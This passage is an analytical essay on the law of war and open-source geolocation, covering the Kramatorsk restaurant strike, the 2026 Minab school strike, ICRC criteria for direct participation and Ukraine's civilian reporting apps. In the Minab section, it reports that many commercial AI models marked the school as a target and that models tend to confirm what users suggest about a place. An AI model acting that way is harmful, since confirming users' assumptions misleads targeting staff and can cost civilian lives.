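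Russia's Defence Ministry said it had hit a temporary command post and killed two generals, up to 50 officers and up to 20 foreign mercenaries. Truth Hounds found that the site was an ordinary restaurant with 40 to 50 customers on the ground floor and terrace, about half of them unarmed, off-duty soldiers. An officer had booked the basement for a birthday party, with about 20 guests due at 1 p.m. and another 20 at 7 p.m. The explosion destroyed the dining hall but left the basement largely intact.

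The day after the strike, Ukraine's security service, the SSU, announced the arrest of a man suspected of helping Russia aim the missile. It said he had observed and recorded the restaurant at about 5 p.m. and then left. Ottinetti and colleagues estimate the launch time from the city's air-raid alert, which ended at 7:14 p.m. They infer that Ukraine was tracking no missile then, so the flight lasted no more than about 15 minutes. The nearest Russian territory in the direction the missile came from is about 140 km away, a flight of at least nine minutes at 900 km/h. The reported sighting was therefore about two and a quarter hours old at launch, after which nobody could redirect or recall the missile.

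This timeline depends on the SSU being right about the man and on Russia having no later source. The booking could also explain the timing. The officer had made it a month ahead, and the missile landed half an hour after the second group of guests was due. If Russian planners knew about the booking, they had some reason to expect soldiers in the basement at 7:29 p.m., even without a fresh sighting. But they would not have known from the booking who was eating upstairs.

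Ottinetti and colleagues argue that when the target is a temporary gathering, Article 57 requires the attacker to judge whether the people will still be there on impact, as well as to confirm that they were there before launch. They recommend "renewed verification" whenever there is a meaningful delay between finding the target, authorising the launch and the expected impact. In their view, an attacker who cannot keep enough control over the target or the weapon's effects should not fire. They think all of this follows from existing rules, so they do not propose a new one.

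An army may attack enemy soldiers who are off duty, but a few soldiers at dinner do not turn a restaurant into a military objective. Truth Hounds did not settle whether the strike on the Ria Lounge broke the rule of distinction. It called the strike a war crime because Russia used a warhead of about 500 kg on a temporary target in a crowded city centre. It thinks this shows that the attackers knew the civilian harm might be excessive.

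That inference is the weakest step in the argument. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a prosecutor has to prove the attacker knew the harm would be clearly excessive. Ottinetti and colleagues consider a similar inference not enough on its own for a strike on Vinnytsia in July 2022, which killed 29 people. The cases may differ because air force officers and arms firms had scheduled a working meeting at the Vinnytsia site, a more valuable target than a birthday party. A defence lawyer would argue that the officers who fired at Kramatorsk believed they were hitting a command post. It is easier to argue that Russia broke the duty to verify, because that depends on what it could have checked. Even on that point, Ottinetti and colleagues express only "serious doubts".

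### Why an old photo raises the same problem

A photo shows an officer where a target was when it was taken, and that information ages until the missile lands. Suppose a restaurant customer had posted a picture of the soldiers at 5 p.m. and an analyst had needed two and a half hours to locate it, as Molfar's did in Donetsk. Russia would have fired on older information than its informant gave it. A model that located the picture in a minute would have removed most of that delay, so faster geolocation could make a strike better informed.

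A photo has weaknesses that an informant does not. An officer can phone an informant and ask who else is in the room, but a photo shows only what the photographer chose to include, so a soldier's selfie may leave out the family at the next table. A picture posted at 5 p.m. may also be a week old, and most platforms remove the recorded time from the file.

Information can also be years out of date. In July 2023 a missile landed in a residential area of Zlatopil, in the Kharkiv region, 20 to 30 metres from a café that a pro-Kremlin Telegram channel named as the target. Residents said the café had been closed for years.

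### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school, beside a Revolutionary Guards naval base in Minab, southern Iran. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026), from an openly partisan outlet, gives a local prosecutor's final count of 156 dead, 120 of them pupils. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157.

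The missiles seem to have hit the building the planners chose, but the planners were wrong about what it was. According to Crust News's summary of the preliminary American findings, Central Command relied on Defense Intelligence Agency records that still listed the building as part of the base. It once was, but The New York Times (2026) found that it was fenced off at some point between 2013 and 2016. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that Google Earth shows an outdoor play area as early as 2017.

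After the strike, open-source analysts quickly located the school. New Lines Magazine's *Investigation Debunks Claims IRGC Bombed Iranian School* (2026) describes a search that began with a video of the ruins and a tip that the school stood beside the naval base on a particular street. About half an hour of searching on public maps produced a probable match, and other analysts independently found the same coordinates. The school's brightly coloured walls had been visible on Google Earth for up to eight years. The school also had a website, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. Image geolocation could therefore have been used to check the target, by matching the school's own pictures to the building on the list.

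The protocol requires attackers who are in doubt to presume that a school is not in military use, but this protects nobody if the planners have no doubts. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to question the target unless they compared current satellite photos with older ones. But according to CNN's sources, as retold in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts that the intelligence needed rechecking, and officials ignored them for "expediency". If that is true, it would be hard to argue that a check was not feasible when the software had prompted one.

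By mid-October the Pentagon had not published its own findings. According to Crust News, Bloomberg reported on 15 October that the investigation had been nearly finished for months and that aides to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to hold it until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The Pentagon investigation reportedly blames flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and an overreliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises an earlier Bloomberg investigation that also lists staff cuts as a cause. All these accounts come from unnamed officials describing an unpublished document.

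Semafor's sources blame people and not AI, but both may have contributed. People decide to rely too much on a program, and a program that draws on an old database will repeat the database's errors. In Vals AI's tests, many commercial models also marked the Minab school as a target.

In conclusions published in September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to *UN Report*, an Antiwar.com article (Anzalone, 2026), the mission concluded that the US had aimed at the school building and rejected the idea that a missile meant for the base had strayed. The planners may not have known that the building was a school, but the mission thought they had no excuse for not knowing, since the school was "clearly identifiable" and the failure to update the database "went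 beyond mere negligence". That wording matters because an honest mistake is not a war crime, and lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough. The State Department said it did not consider the report credible.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) made a narrower argument in March, soon after the first reports of the preliminary findings, that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. That claim requires proof that someone could have made the check, but not proof of what anyone knew.

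Better tools make more checks feasible. A staff with thousands of targets and few analysts might once have argued that it could not compare old and new pictures of every building. That argument is weaker for an army that uses AI to assemble targets in bulk, because it can also use AI to look for changes such as play areas and new walls. A person would still have to review the results, because models tend to confirm what the user suggests about a place.

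### When a civilian loses protection

The protocol protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", but does not define direct participation. The ICRC proposed a definition in its *Interpretive Guidance* of 2009, after several years of meetings with experts. An act counts only if it meets all three of these criteria:

- **Threshold of harm:** the act is likely to damage the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to cause death, injury or destruction among people and objects protected from attack.
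- **Direct causation:** the act causes that harm in one step, or is an integral part of a specific, coordinated military operation that does.
- **Belligerent nexus:** the act is specifically designed to cause that harm in support of one side and to the detriment of the other.

The enemy may attack a civilian who meets all three, but only while the participation lasts. It may not shoot a civilian it has captured, but it may put them on trial, because civilians do not have a soldier's immunity for ordinary acts of war.

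A bystander who films a strike and posts the video does not meet the nexus criterion, even if an enemy officer later uses the video to correct his aim, because the bystander meant to show people what had happened. Causation is usually missing too, since the video does no harm until an officer finds it and decides to act on it. A government may still punish the post under its own law, as the Gulf states did, but breaking that law does not make the person a lawful target. A journalist who locates a video and publishes the result is normally protected for the same reasons.

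Rybar's post about the Kyiv workshop comes closer to direct participation. The people behind it published coordinates and called for missiles, so they clearly meant to help one side harm the other. Causation is harder to establish, because they addressed the public and nobody has shown that the post formed part of a planned operation. If they had sent the same coordinates to a missile unit that had asked for them, they would probably have met the causation criterion as well.

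### Ukraine's reporting tools

Ukraine has invited its citizens to report directly to the armed forces. In March 2022 its Ministry of Digital Transformation launched e-Enemy (*eVoroh*), a Telegram chatbot for reporting Russian troops and equipment. Users confirm their identity through Diia, Ukraine's app for official documents and services, and then describe what they saw and where, with pictures if they have them. A separate app for reporting missiles and drones in flight, ePPO, followed that October. Users point their phone towards a weapon they see or hear and press a button, and the app sends the phone's position and the direction to the air defences.

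e-Enemy users meet the nexus criterion, because they report in order to help Ukraine's forces against Russia's. Whether they meet the causation criterion depends on what they report and when. A message that a column is passing a certain crossroads now, which a drone crew or artillery unit uses within minutes, is close to the ICRC's own examples of direct participation, such as identifying targets and sending tactical intelligence to attacking forces. A message that soldiers moved into a school last week goes into a general picture that officers may or may not use, which looks more like ordinary intelligence gathering. Users do not find out which of these their message turned out to be, so they cannot know whether they lost their protection by sending it.

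ePPO reports are more immediate, because crews can only use them while the weapon is in the air. Shooting down a missile harms the enemy's military operations, so the harm criterion is probably met even though the aim is to save lives. The ICRC's guidance makes an exception for people who defend themselves or others against unlawful violence. A user who reports a drone heading for an apartment block could try to rely on that exception, but someone who hears an engine at night can't tell whether it is heading for homes or an air base.

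An e-Enemy or ePPO user takes part for perhaps a minute, and Russian forces would find it very hard to identify and attack the person in that time. The greater danger comes later, at checkpoints and in occupied towns, where a soldier who finds a picture of a tank on someone's phone may assume the owner sent it to the Ukrainian army. An innocent picture looks the same on the phone as one sent as a report. The ICRC's guidance calls for a presumption of protection in case of doubt, but that depends on the soldier's restraint.

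### Analysts who work for a company

Employees of a company like Molfar remain civilians if they are not part of the armed forces. Under the ICRC's guidance, analysing tactical intelligence counts as direct participation if it is an integral part of a specific operation. At the Pyatnashka base, a month passed between Molfar's report and the fire. If army drones checked the site first, as Molfar says they did elsewhere, several decisions separated the analysts from the strike. In that case, they probably did not participate directly under the one-step test.

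According to Molfar's first account, the explosions at the training ground came two days after it passed on the location, which makes that case harder to judge. An analyst who was on a call with a drone crew and matched its video to a building as the crew prepared to attack would almost certainly meet all three criteria. Distance makes no difference, so an analyst in Kyiv or abroad could be a participant while someone living next to the target was not. Someone who works full time under the orders of a military unit may count as a member of the armed forces even without formally belonging to them, and would then have no civilian protection at any time.

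### Where lawyers disagree

The guidance is the ICRC's own view and binds no state. Several of the experts the ICRC consulted asked it to remove their names. Michael Schmitt, an American law professor and former air force lawyer, published a critique in 2010. He thought the harm criterion left out acts that strengthen one's own side without damaging the enemy's, and that the one-step test left out people he considered participants, such as those who assemble improvised bombs. On a broader reading like his, Molfar's analysts are more likely to count as lawful targets than the ICRC's test suggests.

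The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* does not adopt the ICRC's test either. Its examples of direct participation include relaying information of immediate use in combat, as an artillery spotter or a member of a ground observer corps does. Ground observer corps volunteers watched the sky for enemy aircraft in the Second World War, which is very close to what ePPO's users do. The manual generally does not count independent journalism as direct participation, so its result is the same as the ICRC's for most people who publish.

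Lawyers also disagree about people who report repeatedly. The ICRC holds that civilians regain protection after each act, even if they are likely to do it again. Critics call this a revolving door and argue that someone who reports every day should remain a lawful target between reports. Their view would matter far more to an analyst who sends locations to an intelligence service every week than to a person who used e-Enemy once.

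The most contested part of the ICRC's guidance is whether an army should capture a participant if it safely can. The guidance gives the example of an unarmed civilian in a restaurant who passes targeting information to an attacking air force by radio or mobile phone. The ICRC thinks this person is probably a participant, but that if the other side firmly controls the area, its forces may be able to make an arrest and should not use more force than necessary. Critics, including American military lawyers, reply that the law of war contains no duty to try capture first. Ukraine controlled Kramatorsk and arrested the man it suspected of reporting on the Ria Lounge.
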